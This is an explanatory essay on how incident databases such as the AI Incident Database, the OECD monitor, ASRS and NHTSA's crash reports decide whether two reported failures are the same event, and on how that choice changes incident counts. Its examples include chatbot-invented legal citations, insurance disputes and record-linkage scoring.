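# Deciding when two AI failures count as the same failure

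## What a failure database records

A failure database is a collection of records of things that went wrong. People who weren't involved in the failures use it to look up what happened, count how often it happens and work out how to prevent it. Pilots, security researchers and people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) all contribute to such databases. Whoever runs one has to decide whether each new submission describes a failure already in the database. These decisions determine the total count and affect the chance that anyone will notice a failure recurring.

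An invented case shows the difficulty. A lawyer in Chicago asks a chatbot for court decisions that support a client's argument. The chatbot supplies some that no court issued, and the lawyer files a brief that cites them. A month later, a lawyer in Houston does the same thing with the same chatbot. Three newspapers write about the Chicago lawyer. Only the judge writes about the Houston lawyer, in an order that points out the false citations.

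The number of failures here depends on whether we count reports, events or mechanisms. A *report* is a document or submission that describes a failure. There are at least four, made up of three articles and an order, and a fifth if the Chicago judge also wrote an order. An *event* is one occurrence in the world, with its own time, place and participants. There are two, one filing in each city. A *mechanism* is the causal process that produced a failure and could produce others. There is perhaps one, in which a chatbot makes up a plausible citation and a lawyer does not look it up, but a false citation can come about in more than one way.

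Real cases of this kind are now common. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. This counts as one event because both lawyers were sanctioned over the same brief. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 court decisions around the world have since dealt with material that an AI tool invented. That figure comes from a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The database counts legal decisions, which don't correspond one-to-one with events or lawsuits. One row covers two Florida lawsuits, *Hodges v. Meridian Waste* and *Rieske v. AFS*, while some other lawsuits have a further row with "(2)" after the name.

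Canadian figures show how much the total depends on what is counted. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) reports 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. In 102 of those decisions, the court found or presumed that an AI tool was the source.

Totals can also differ for reasons unrelated to how databases decide that two failures are the same. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three trackers of American cases in early June 2026, when Charlotin had 1,058, the legal research service Lexis 889 and its competitor Westlaw 797. All three count court decisions, and most of the gap between the highest and lowest totals comes from state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases and Westlaw 152. Uneven coverage therefore seems a likelier explanation than different rules for what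 counts as the same failure.

### Types and instances

"How many failures" can mean how many types or how many tokens, a standard distinction in philosophy. Liebesman illustrates it in *Types and Tokens*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count *types*, the general forms, and four if we count *tokens*, the particular inscriptions. Both answers are correct. The terms come from the American philosopher C.S. Peirce, who described a token as a single object or an event that happens once, and also called it an *instance* of its type. In the same way, the Chicago and Houston filings are two instances of failure and, on one way of sorting them, one type.

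The distinction resolves a disagreement between someone who counts two failures and someone who counts one, but it doesn't help them choose a type. The Chicago filing is an instance of "citation invented by this chatbot", "citation invented by some chatbot", "brief that nobody checked" and "false statement to a court". Liebesman observes that ordinary speech allows types of nearly anything, and that philosophers disagree about which things count as types. So two editors who both count types may reach different totals without either making a mistake.

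Two terms in computer security are based on the same distinction. A *weakness* is a general type of flaw, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than it can hold. A *vulnerability* is a particular flaw in a particular product that an attacker can exploit. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product". A vulnerability is therefore an instance in relation to the weakness, but more like a type in relation to break-ins, since a thousand break-ins on different computers may all exploit the same flaw. The two lawyers' case probably contains no vulnerability, because nobody attacked the chatbot and the rules advise against treating behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability.

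### Fault, error and failure

Sorting by type groups failures that look alike. Finding out whether they also arose in the same way requires tracing each one back to its cause, and engineers of dependable computer systems have a vocabulary for this. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which everyday language treats as the same thing. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never do, for instance because the program overwrites the bad value before anything uses it. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

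In the Chicago case, the chain might begin with a fault in how the chatbot produces citations. According to National Magazine, most public chatbots have no access to a legal database and predict what a citation should look like from patterns in their training data. This fault would stay dormant while people ask for recipes, until a request for precedents activates it. The error would be the false citation forming inside the system, and the failure would occur when the citation reaches the lawyer's screen.

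The chain continues because one system's failure is an external fault for the next system that relies on it. The lawyer's office takes in the bad answer, its draft brief contains an error, and the office fails when it files the brief. The court then receives a defective brief. If the judge looks up the citations before ruling, the error stops there and the court's service does not fail.

The Chicago case alone includes two failures, the chatbot's and the law office's, and there would have been a third if a careless judge had accepted the false citation. The number depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A database needs a single point in the chain at which to record a failure, and the AI Incident Database normally uses the moment when the false citation enters a consequential legal process, such as a court filing.

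A mechanism, in these terms, is a chain that could run again. Mechanisms are hard to count because similar failures are imperfect evidence of a shared fault. Faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, and faults with different causes usually produce distinct ones, but Avižienis and colleagues allow exceptions to both. They also define errors as similar when the available means of detection cannot tell them apart.

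A judge detects a fake citation by looking it up and finding nothing, which shows that the case does not exist but not where the citation came from. In *Gharavi v. Google*, which is in Charlotin's database, a declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case, and the court attributed the mistake to reliance on Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service. In *Mata*, Judge Castel attached one of the invented decisions to the sanctions opinion. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially included the decision's full text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it within a few days. A lawyer who copied the citation from either service during those days would have filed the same falsehood as the *Mata* lawyers without using a chatbot.

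The information needed to answer such questions is often missing. In most of Charlotin's rows for January 2026, the column for the AI tool contains only the word "Implied". Two filings in that list may involve the same chatbot, may show an error that all chatbots tend to make, or may have in common only that nobody read them carefully.

### Four databases and their units

Four databases will come up repeatedly, and they differ in what adds one to the total.

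The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public catalogue of security flaws. It gives each flaw an identifier so that people can be confident they are discussing the same one. Each entry covers one vulnerability, and the list has detailed rules for deciding when two flaws count as one.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration, collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers to find deficiencies in the national airspace. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, analysts combine multiple reports of the same event into a single record, so the unit of the database is the event. The total of more than 2.3 million in NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) is the number of reports, not events.

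The AI Incident Database (AIID) archives publicly documented harms and near harms. Its unit is the *incident*, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says that "a report is evidence," and an editor attaches all existing reports about an incident to it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) to track events as they happen and give policymakers evidence. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM's unit is a cluster of news articles that software has grouped as covering the same event. AIM also counts *hazards*, risks of harm that nobody has yet tied to a harmful event. The AIID calls these *issues* and keeps them separate from its incidents.

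Three systems could in principle record the failures involving the two lawyers. The CVE list would probably record neither. If somebody submitted the Houston order, the AIID would record either two incidents or one incident and a *variant*, its editors' word for a distinct incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. AIM would record one at most, because its software scans only the news and no newspaper covered Houston.

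### False merges and false splits

An editor can mistakenly treat two different things as one (a *false merge*) or one thing as two (a *false split*).

A false merge typically hides a second danger. Suppose an editor files *Gharavi* under the same mechanism as the chatbot cases because the result was the same. A law firm that studies the record and bans chatbots will believe it has dealt with the problem, but the same result can still come through the research service. Merging can also be hard to undo. ASRS staff destroy each original report once they have finished with it, to protect the person who sent it. If one record combines reports of two different events, nobody can check the originals to find out.

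A false split exaggerates the total. AIM's software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. If one of the three newspapers covers the Chicago story a week late, AIM may show two events instead of one. The second entry is a *duplicate*, a record of something already recorded. Stories that newspapers return to for weeks probably split most often, which would make famous failures look more frequent than they are.

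Whether a database has wrongly merged two failures or counted one twice depends on what each entry stands for. A single entry for Chicago and Houston is a false merge in a list of events, but it may be correct in a list of mechanisms.

### The question decides the unit

*Compensating victims* requires a record of each event and a list of the people it harmed. The opposing side in Houston paid someone to search for decisions that do not exist, and an entry about Chicago does not help compensate them, however well it describes the chatbot.

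For *repairing products*, the natural unit to count is the fault, or in security work the vulnerability. If one change to the chatbot would have prevented both filings, the developer has one fault to fix, and that would be true however many filings it affected. National Magazine argues that Canadian courts have spent two years penalising individual users while asking nothing of the companies whose tools fabricate the cases. The argument is strong where a tool is the common source, but weaker for the 36 Canadian decisions in which the court made no finding about AI. Courts can also act on the filings themselves. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, a check that works on false citations from any source. Courts may therefore see all these cases as one mechanism, a failure to check citations, while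 developers see a separate mechanism for each fault they have to fix.

*Estimating risk* again requires a count of events, along with the *exposure*, which is the amount of use during which a failure could have happened. Two false filings would be alarming among a hundred chatbot-assisted briefs but not among a million. The *base rate* is the number of failures divided by the exposure, and for legal filings both numbers are in doubt. UNC Law Library notes that the known cases include only those in which somebody got caught and the court reported it.

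*Learning causes* requires information about mechanisms, and the events worth comparing may include some that did no harm. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and struck a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach at the same place, narrowly missed the mountaintop and landed safely. A list of accidents would have left out that earlier event, which contained the warning. The other airline had told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA began operating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 to provide one.

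## Where one event ends and another begins

The false filings in Chicago and Houston are easy to count as separate events, since different people made them in different cities a month apart. Many failures are harder to separate. Over several years, Dutch officials wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations placed severe financial burdens on the families, and many children ended up in foster care. The AIID has a single record for all the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between grouping all the harm under one event and treating the harm to each family as its own incident.

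### Four tests and where they fail

The most obvious test of whether two reports describe one event is whether they give the same time and place. This works for a car crash, because two witnesses who name the same junction and the same minute are almost certainly describing one collision. It works badly for a fraud, because the stages of a fraud can happen in different places on different days. If a swindler clones a woman's voice, phones her father in another country on Monday and receives his money on Wednesday, that is still one fraud.

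The *same cause* test counts the stages of the fraud as one event, but it merges too much in other cases. If a design fault makes a hundred cars brake suddenly and crash, on different roads in different years, the test counts all hundred crashes as one event. It is also unclear how far back to trace a cause. The design fault may itself come from a rushed schedule that also produced a faulty door lock.

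The *same victims* criterion fails when one person is harmed twice. Suppose a scoring program wrongly refuses a man a loan in March and again in June. A lender who corrected the first refusal would still have to correct the second.

*Same decision* works when somebody chose to use a system. A firm that decides once to screen job applicants with software is responsible for every rejection that follows. But a single collision between two aircraft involves separate decisions by two crews and perhaps an air traffic controller.

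Combining the four tests doesn't help much. If two reports must match on all of them, the stages of the fraud count as separate events again. If one match is enough, events merge in chains. The March refusal has the same victim as the June refusal, the June refusal has the same cause as another person's, and so on until every wrong refusal the program made counts as one event.

### Davidson's test and Quine's objection

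In *The Individuation of Events* (1969), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that events are the same exactly when they have all the same causes and effects, which are themselves events. He meant this test to work for every event.

The test works well when the same event is described in different ways. One newspaper writes that the Chicago lawyer filed a brief, and another that the lawyer misled the court. The filing and the misleading had the same causes and consequences, so they were one event. The Houston filing led to an order from a different judge, so it was a separate event.

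The philosopher W.V. Quine objected in *Events and Reification* (1985) that the test is circular. Causes and effects are themselves events, so nobody can check whether *x* and *y* have the same causes without already knowing when two events are the same. Suppose one report attributes the Chicago citation to "the spring update" and another attributes it to "the new search feature". Deciding whether these are one cause or two raises the same kind of question as the filings did, and the test would require comparing the causes of those causes.

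Quine proposed instead that events are the same when they occupy the same region of space and time. Davidson accepted the objection and adopted Quine's view in a reply published the same year. He had earlier worried about a metal ball that warms up and rotates through 35 degrees during the same minute. On Quine's view the warming and the rotation are one event, which seems odd because an engineer might stop one without stopping the other.

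Quine's criterion is clearer than Davidson's, but it doesn't determine which events a database editor should count. The Dutch scandal fills a large region of space and time, and one family's ordeal fills a small region inside it, so by Quine's criterion they are different events. The editor still has to decide which of them should add one to a total.

### The rules of the AI Incident Database

In the AIID guide of 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor define an incident as a "specific event or traceable episode". They give editors separate rules for settling common boundary disputes rather than a general theory of events.

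Editors normally attach later reports to the original incident, whether the reports add victims, correct figures, or describe a lawsuit, recall, sanction or apology. In the guide's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice goes into the existing record. A recall notice can also reveal previously undocumented incidents, which may need new records.

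A long episode still needs a single date. Editors use the day of the harmful event if there was one, and otherwise the date of the earliest documented harm. They use the date of a lawsuit or recall only if they cannot establish when the harm happened. A class action filed in 2026 about a pricing program that began overcharging people in 2021 belongs under 2021. This is reasonable for a single record, but a chart of incidents by year would leave this one out of the four later years in which the overcharging continued.

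A coordinated campaign may count as one incident if the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Atherton and McGregor usually prefer separate incidents when sources independently document distinct victims, dates, countries or mechanisms, and separate records would make the incidents easier to find. A study that reports only a pattern, with no identifiable events, counts as an issue rather than an incident.

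Editors may also record both a whole campaign and one event inside it, provided that the smaller event has something of its own that is useful to look up, such as a date, victim or consequence. The same report may support both records. Editors link the two as related incidents and treat neither as a duplicate. Atherton and McGregor warn against making a record for every post, image or target just to increase the number of records.

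The rule makes sense for an archive that people search, but it affects the total. For example, a ring of fraudsters might make 40 calls with cloned voices. One call costs a retired teacher in Ohio her savings and leads to a prosecution. Another leads a Spanish bank to refund a customer. An editor could properly create one record for the ring and one for each of these two calls. This adds three to the total, which doesn't match the number of operations (one), calls (40), or calls with well-documented consequences (two).

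In general, a campaign with *k* separately recorded parts adds *k* + 1 to the total. A researcher can correct for this by leaving out either the campaign records or the records of their parts, but first has to work out which are which. The link between related incidents is not enough for this, because editors also use it for events that merely share an actor, a mechanism or a history of litigation. Adding up the reports attached to each incident can also count the same thing twice, because one report can appear under both a campaign and its part.

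It is hard to judge how much this inflates the AIID's total, because the guide gives no figure for overlapping records. Atherton and McGregor list the rule as new or clarified in this version, so a rise in incidents after October 2026 could partly reflect editors applying it more often. But by 2024 the AIID already had broad records of Russian disinformation campaigns as well as a record for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.

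### Cases that strain the rules

Some of the difficulty lies in the failures themselves. Paeth and colleagues, two of whom wrote the guide, drew on more than 750 incidents, documented by over 3,000 reports, to find cases that were hard to handle with the AIID's editing methods. Their review, presented at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), sorts these cases into four overlapping patterns.

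One pattern is *temporal ambiguity*. In the Dutch case, it is unclear when the discriminatory components entered the decision process and when, or whether, the harm ended. Ongoing disinformation campaigns raise the same problem because the material keeps changing and journalists often combine separate episodes into one larger story.

*Multiplicity* arises when one system harms many people in much the same way. The AIID has several entries for crashes involving the same vehicle models, and the reports often lack the technical details needed to tell the crashes apart. One entry from 2024 concerns a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Under the current guide, an investigation would normally be classed as a response to the crashes. If some of those crashes also have their own records, the total includes them twice.

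Paeth and colleagues also found *aggregate harms*, which are spread so widely that no individual victim may be identifiable. Their example is a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the 2020 US election. No particular recommendation clearly harmed any of those viewers, so an editor may have no smaller events to separate. The AIID still records such cases as incidents.

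The remaining pattern is *epistemic uncertainty*, meaning that facts about an incident are unavailable or permanently lost. A company may have kept inadequate logs, or someone may have destroyed them. The claim that an AI system caused the harm also depends on what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues conclude that missing information would be a problem even for a database that companies were legally required to report to.

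The editors reviewed their own hard cases. Their review is good evidence that the boundary problems are real, but they did not estimate what share of the 750 incidents has any of the four patterns. That share would matter a great deal to anyone using the total. If one record in fifty has a doubtful boundary, the count is roughly right, unless those few records could each be split into thousands.

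They mostly suggest ways to work with uncertainty. For repeated failures of one system, they point to the AIID's category of variants and to specialised databases, such as one for political deepfakes. For doubtful facts, they recommend the approach used in the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme, which researchers had applied to 188 of the incidents. GMF annotators mark each cause as known or only potential, and keep the passage and reasoning they relied on so that a later reader can revise the judgement without starting again. Another scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, classifies types of harm. Its developers repeatedly revised their definitions and examples, which reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it.

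These remedies help more with describing what happened than with counting incidents. An editor can mark the cause of a crash as "potential" but cannot mark a record as potentially two incidents.

### Drawing the line in advance

Aviation avoids much of this trouble by tying an accident to a flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common rules for air travel, defines an accident in Annex 13 to its founding convention as an occurrence associated with the operation of an aircraft, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone who did so has got off. Someone must suffer a fatal or serious injury, or the aircraft must be seriously damaged or go missing. For statistics, ICAO counts an injury as fatal if the person dies within 30 days of the accident.

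The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but it lets two statisticians working independently reach the same figure. The definition also lets them count accidents without first agreeing on a cause. Two crashes caused by one design fault are two accidents because they happened on two flights.

A collision between two aircraft is harder to count because it involves two flights, each of which meets the definition. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents and publishes the statistics, counts such a collision as one accident. In August 2009, a private plane and a sightseeing helicopter collided over the Hudson River in New York, killing all nine people aboard. The two aircraft were flying under different rules, so the accident belongs in two categories of the statistics but only once in the national total. The NTSB notes in its tables that the categories may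 not add up to the total because of collisions like this one. The AIID could treat campaigns the same way, keeping records for each campaign and its parts but counting the campaign once in the total.

The OECD defines an AI incident much more loosely, as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to harm. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) explain that they chose this wording because small incidents may accumulate into a serious one. A thousand minor privacy breaches could therefore count as both a thousand incidents and a single serious incident.

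That flexibility is useful for harms like those in the Dutch case, which would be hard to fit into an aviation-style definition. But Perset and Aranda do not specify what makes several events a series or when a series ends, and a "circumstance" may have no clear start date. Their definition works better for deciding whether something belongs on a list than for deciding how many entries it should get. On the OECD's own monitor, the number of entries is determined by the grouping software.

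### What a company would have to report in Europe

The boundary matters more when the law requires a report, because a company must then know whether it has a new incident or more information about an old one. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

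The Act does not define "incident" on its own. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) fills part of the gap with a causation test, which is met if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. The link can be indirect, as when a program misreads a scan and a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis based on that reading. But the draft has no rule for deciding whether repeated harms are one incident or several.

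Suppose a fault in a hospital's triage program makes it rate some heart patients as low risk. One patient dies in June and another in October. The provider could argue that this is one serious incident, because a single malfunction led to both deaths. A regulator could count two, because there were two wrong ratings and two deaths. The Act's wording permits either reading. In a footnote on other EU laws, the Commission says that "event" seems to mean the bare occurrence and "incident" its concrete result, which slightly favours the regulator. The count affects reporting deadlines, because a provider has at most ten days to report a death after learning of the incident. On the provider's reading, it is unclear whether the October death starts a new ten-day period.

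The European Commission wants reports of fundamental rights breaches only when they significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from different ethnic backgrounds. One rejected candidate would probably not be enough, so the incident is the whole pattern of rejections, whereas a single death is enough to require a report. A total of all serious incidents under Article 73 would therefore add individual deaths to patterns that affect thousands of people.

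The Act's definition of a "widespread infringement" comes closest to a test of sameness. One form covers conduct by the same operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time and has common features, such as the same unlawful practice. But Article 73 uses the definition to shorten a deadline, requiring providers to report a serious incident within two days instead of the usual fifteen if it is also a widespread infringement.

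Even when people agree on the number of incidents, the number of notifications may differ, because a provider reports each incident to the authorities of every member state where it occurred. If the provider does not know exactly where it occurred, the place of business of the organisation using the system counts as the location. This rule gives the authorities a practical answer to the problem that Quine's test faces when a software failure has no obvious location.

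There may be few such reports to count for some time. Article 73 had a start date of 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little to apply to until then.

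### The World Trade Center: one occurrence or two

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew an airliner into the North Tower of the World Trade Center. About 16 minutes later, others flew a second airliner into the South Tower, and both towers collapsed. The developer Larry Silverstein had leased the complex seven weeks before and had insured it with some two dozen insurers for about $3.5 billion per "occurrence". Silverstein argued that there had been two occurrences, which would have doubled the limit to about $7 billion, and the insurers argued that there had been one.

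The tests from the start of this section give conflicting answers. The crashes happened at different times, in different buildings, and mostly killed different people, but they were part of a single plan. The parties in court could accept all of these facts and still disagree about how many events had occurred.

Most of the insurers had agreed to provide cover but had not yet issued final policies, so the courts had to work out which wording each had accepted. Silverstein's broker, Willis, had circulated a form that defined an occurrence as all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes", whatever the period or area involved. The form from Travelers, one of the insurers, used the word "occurrence" without defining it.

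In 2003 a federal appeals court held that three insurers bound by the Willis definition owed for one occurrence, reasoning that two crashes under a coordinated plan were at the very least a series of similar causes. It found the word "occurrence" ambiguous in the Travelers form and left it to a jury to decide what the parties had meant. Earlier cases gave some support to counting two occurrences. In 1959, for example, New York's highest court counted the collapse of two walls, about 50 minutes apart in the same rainstorm, as two accidents.

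In 2004, a jury decided that most of the remaining insurers had accepted the Willis form. Later that year, a second jury found that the crashes were two occurrences for nine insurers under the Travelers form, which raised the most Silverstein could collect to about $4.6 billion. The two crashes therefore counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others. The NTSB counts them as two accidents in its statistics because each airliner was on a separate flight.

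The Willis definition settled the number of occurrences for the insurers who had accepted it. Its breadth would cause trouble elsewhere, because under the same words the Chicago and Houston filings might well be one occurrence, and so might every false citation the chatbot ever produced. Somebody also still has to judge which causes are "similar". The definition settled only what those insurers owed, and it gave the second jury no reason to think the attack was really one event, because the insurers before that jury had agreed to something else.

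People who disagree about how to count failures usually prefer a particular total. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had. Unless the Commission defines "incident", each company can choose what counts as one, and a company that treats a series of failures as a single incident will report fewer.

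## Finding several reports of the same event

After deciding what counts as one event, an editor has to find the reports that describe it. This takes a minute for the Chicago and Houston filings, because there are only four or five documents to read. A database with thousands of reports needs a quicker method. Statisticians call the task *record linkage*, and much of the software for it still follows *A Theory for Record Linkage*, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter of Canada's national statistics bureau published in 1969.

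### Weighing the evidence field by field

The method compares two records one field at a time, using two probabilities for each. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same event, and it is below 1 because people make mistakes. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different events. It is above 0 because different events can share a value by coincidence.

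A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score, and a field that differs adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Because the logarithms are base 2, each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

Suppose an editor compares reports of false court filings on three fields, using these invented probabilities:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Score if it agrees | Score if it differs |
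|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.57 | −4.29 |
| Month of filing | 0.90 | 0.10 | +3.17 | −3.17 |
| AI tool | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.68 | −1.32 |

Agreement on the tool adds little to the score, because half of all unrelated pairs involve the same popular chatbot. Two articles that agree on everything score 9.42. An article about Chicago and the order about Houston agree only on the tool and score −6.78. A late article about the Chicago lawyer might give the month of the sanctions hearing instead of the filing. It would then agree with an earlier article on the city and tool but not the month, and the pair would score 3.08.

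Fellegi and Sunter handle such middling scores with two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper threshold, leaves pairs below the lower one unlinked, and sends the rest to a person. They proved that this rule leaves the fewest pairs for human review, for whatever rates of false and missed links the user will accept.

With thresholds at 8 and 0, the software in the example links only pairs that agree on all three fields. These include 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68%, of the true matches. The software rejects the 5% in which the city differs, and a person has to review the other 27%. Among pairs that describe different events, it wrongly links 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50, or one in a thousand.

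A false-merge rate of one in a thousand produces many errors because 1,000 reports make 499,500 pairs. If 250 of those pairs are true matches, the software links about 171 of them correctly and makes about 499 false merges, so roughly three quarters of its links are wrong. It also sends about 9,500 pairs to a person. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of reports, while the number of true matches usually grows much more slowly. A larger database therefore needs a higher threshold or a more distinctive field, such as the lawyer's name.

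Adding the scores also assumes that the fields are independent. If the editor included both the courthouse and the judge, the total would count nearly the same coincidence twice.

### Matching before the names disappear

At the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), human analysts match and combine reports of the same event when they first screen them, while they can still see the exact date, time and place. For example, if a jet descends too early and passes close to another aircraft, the captain, the first officer and the air traffic controller may each send in a report. The combined record can keep each account as a separate narrative, which preserves any disagreement between the pilots and the controller.

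Staff then remove whatever might identify the people involved. The public record gives a month instead of a date and a six-hour block instead of a time, and the letters ZZZ often stand in for the airport. This makes a missed match very hard to correct. Two records from the same month, with the same type of aircraft and similar stories, could describe one near miss or two, and neither outsiders nor staff can tell which, because staff have destroyed the original reports. Removing these details also makes it hard to measure how often the analysts make matching errors.

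Experience in drug safety suggests that anonymising reports makes duplicates harder to find. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, held 44 million reports in January 2026. National agencies send it anonymised reports, and the originals often contain much more information. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) tested matching software on pairs that national agencies had confirmed as duplicates. Some of those pairs contain so little information in VigiBase that even a human reader could not recognise them as duplicates. An earlier version of the software used patients' initials, but VigiBase no longer contains them.

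### One crash, several filings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has a Standing General Order, in force since 2021, that requires named companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA matches reports of the same crash and publishes the result, but withholds the identifying details.

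Under the original order, one crash could produce several reports. Auto Innovators' *Comment to PRA Notice on SGO* (2021), from a car industry group, gives the example of a vehicle with a camera, a radar and processors from three suppliers. The carmaker and all three suppliers would have to report the same crash.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, mostly ends this duplication. When several companies are responsible for a vehicle or its equipment, only one of them has to report, unless another has "materially different information". NHTSA encourages, but does not require, a company that knows it is filing a second report on a crash to cite the first report's number in its narrative. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, says the agency is keeping the order in this form for now and plans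 to turn it into a regulation.

The public data has three identifiers for handling the remaining duplicates. Each report gets a *Report ID*, which stays the same when the company updates it, and a *Report Version*, which goes up with each update. A *Same Incident ID* links different reports of one crash. Suppose a robotaxi's developer reports a collision and later sends an update because a passenger has claimed an injury. The company operating the car also reports it, because it has a witness statement. The three resulting rows have two Report IDs but should share one Same Incident ID.

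NHTSA generates the Same Incident ID from information in the reports. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the ID can be missing, wrong or different between versions of one report when, for example, the vehicle identification number is missing or incorrect. NHTSA also says its own charts may count a crash twice if the agency has too little information to match the reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which defines the data fields under the previous version of the order, says the public files omit the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and give only the month of the crash, so outsiders would struggle to redo the matching.

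Researchers who use the files have to remove the duplicates first. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injuries in automated-driving crashes, started with 2,295 rows covering July 2021 to June 2025. It kept the latest version of each report, merged reports by Same Incident ID, and checked possible duplicates against details such as the timing and the vehicles' movements. This left 1,520 incidents, so counting rows would have overstated the number of crashes by about half.

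In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) checked how well the Same Incident ID links reports of the same crash. Of 3,773 filings, 437 were earlier versions of other filings. After Jang excluded crashes in parking lots and those without confirmed automated driving, the remaining 3,031 reports described 2,668 distinct incidents. The identifier missed five pairs, or 0.19% of the incidents. It also linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and its parent General Motors, and 139 from Waymo and the transport company Transdev, contrary to a common belief that it only links reports from the same company.

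The 0.19% is probably a minimum, because the narratives in all five missed pairs cite each other's report numbers, and a pair without that clue would be much harder to find. Jang did not measure the opposite error, in which one identifier joins two different crashes. Even so, the figure suggests matching works very well when an agency has exact dates and vehicle numbers and the companies must report.

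The new rule makes comparisons over time harder. Filings per crash should have fallen after June 2025, when most of the duplicate reporting ended, so a chart of filings could show a decline even if safety did not improve.

### Grouping news articles by software

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) works only from news articles. According to the OECD's September 2025 description, AIM starts with Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that cover the same event. AIM takes the roughly 1,000 clusters a day that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition".

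Language models then sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards clusters whose summaries seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest. The two models repeat the process on the full text of each article. If the articles' labels differ from the cluster's, the cluster takes the most common label among its articles. If two of the three Chicago newspapers wrote mainly about what chatbots might do to the courts, AIM could record the filing as a hazard even though the filing had already caused harm.

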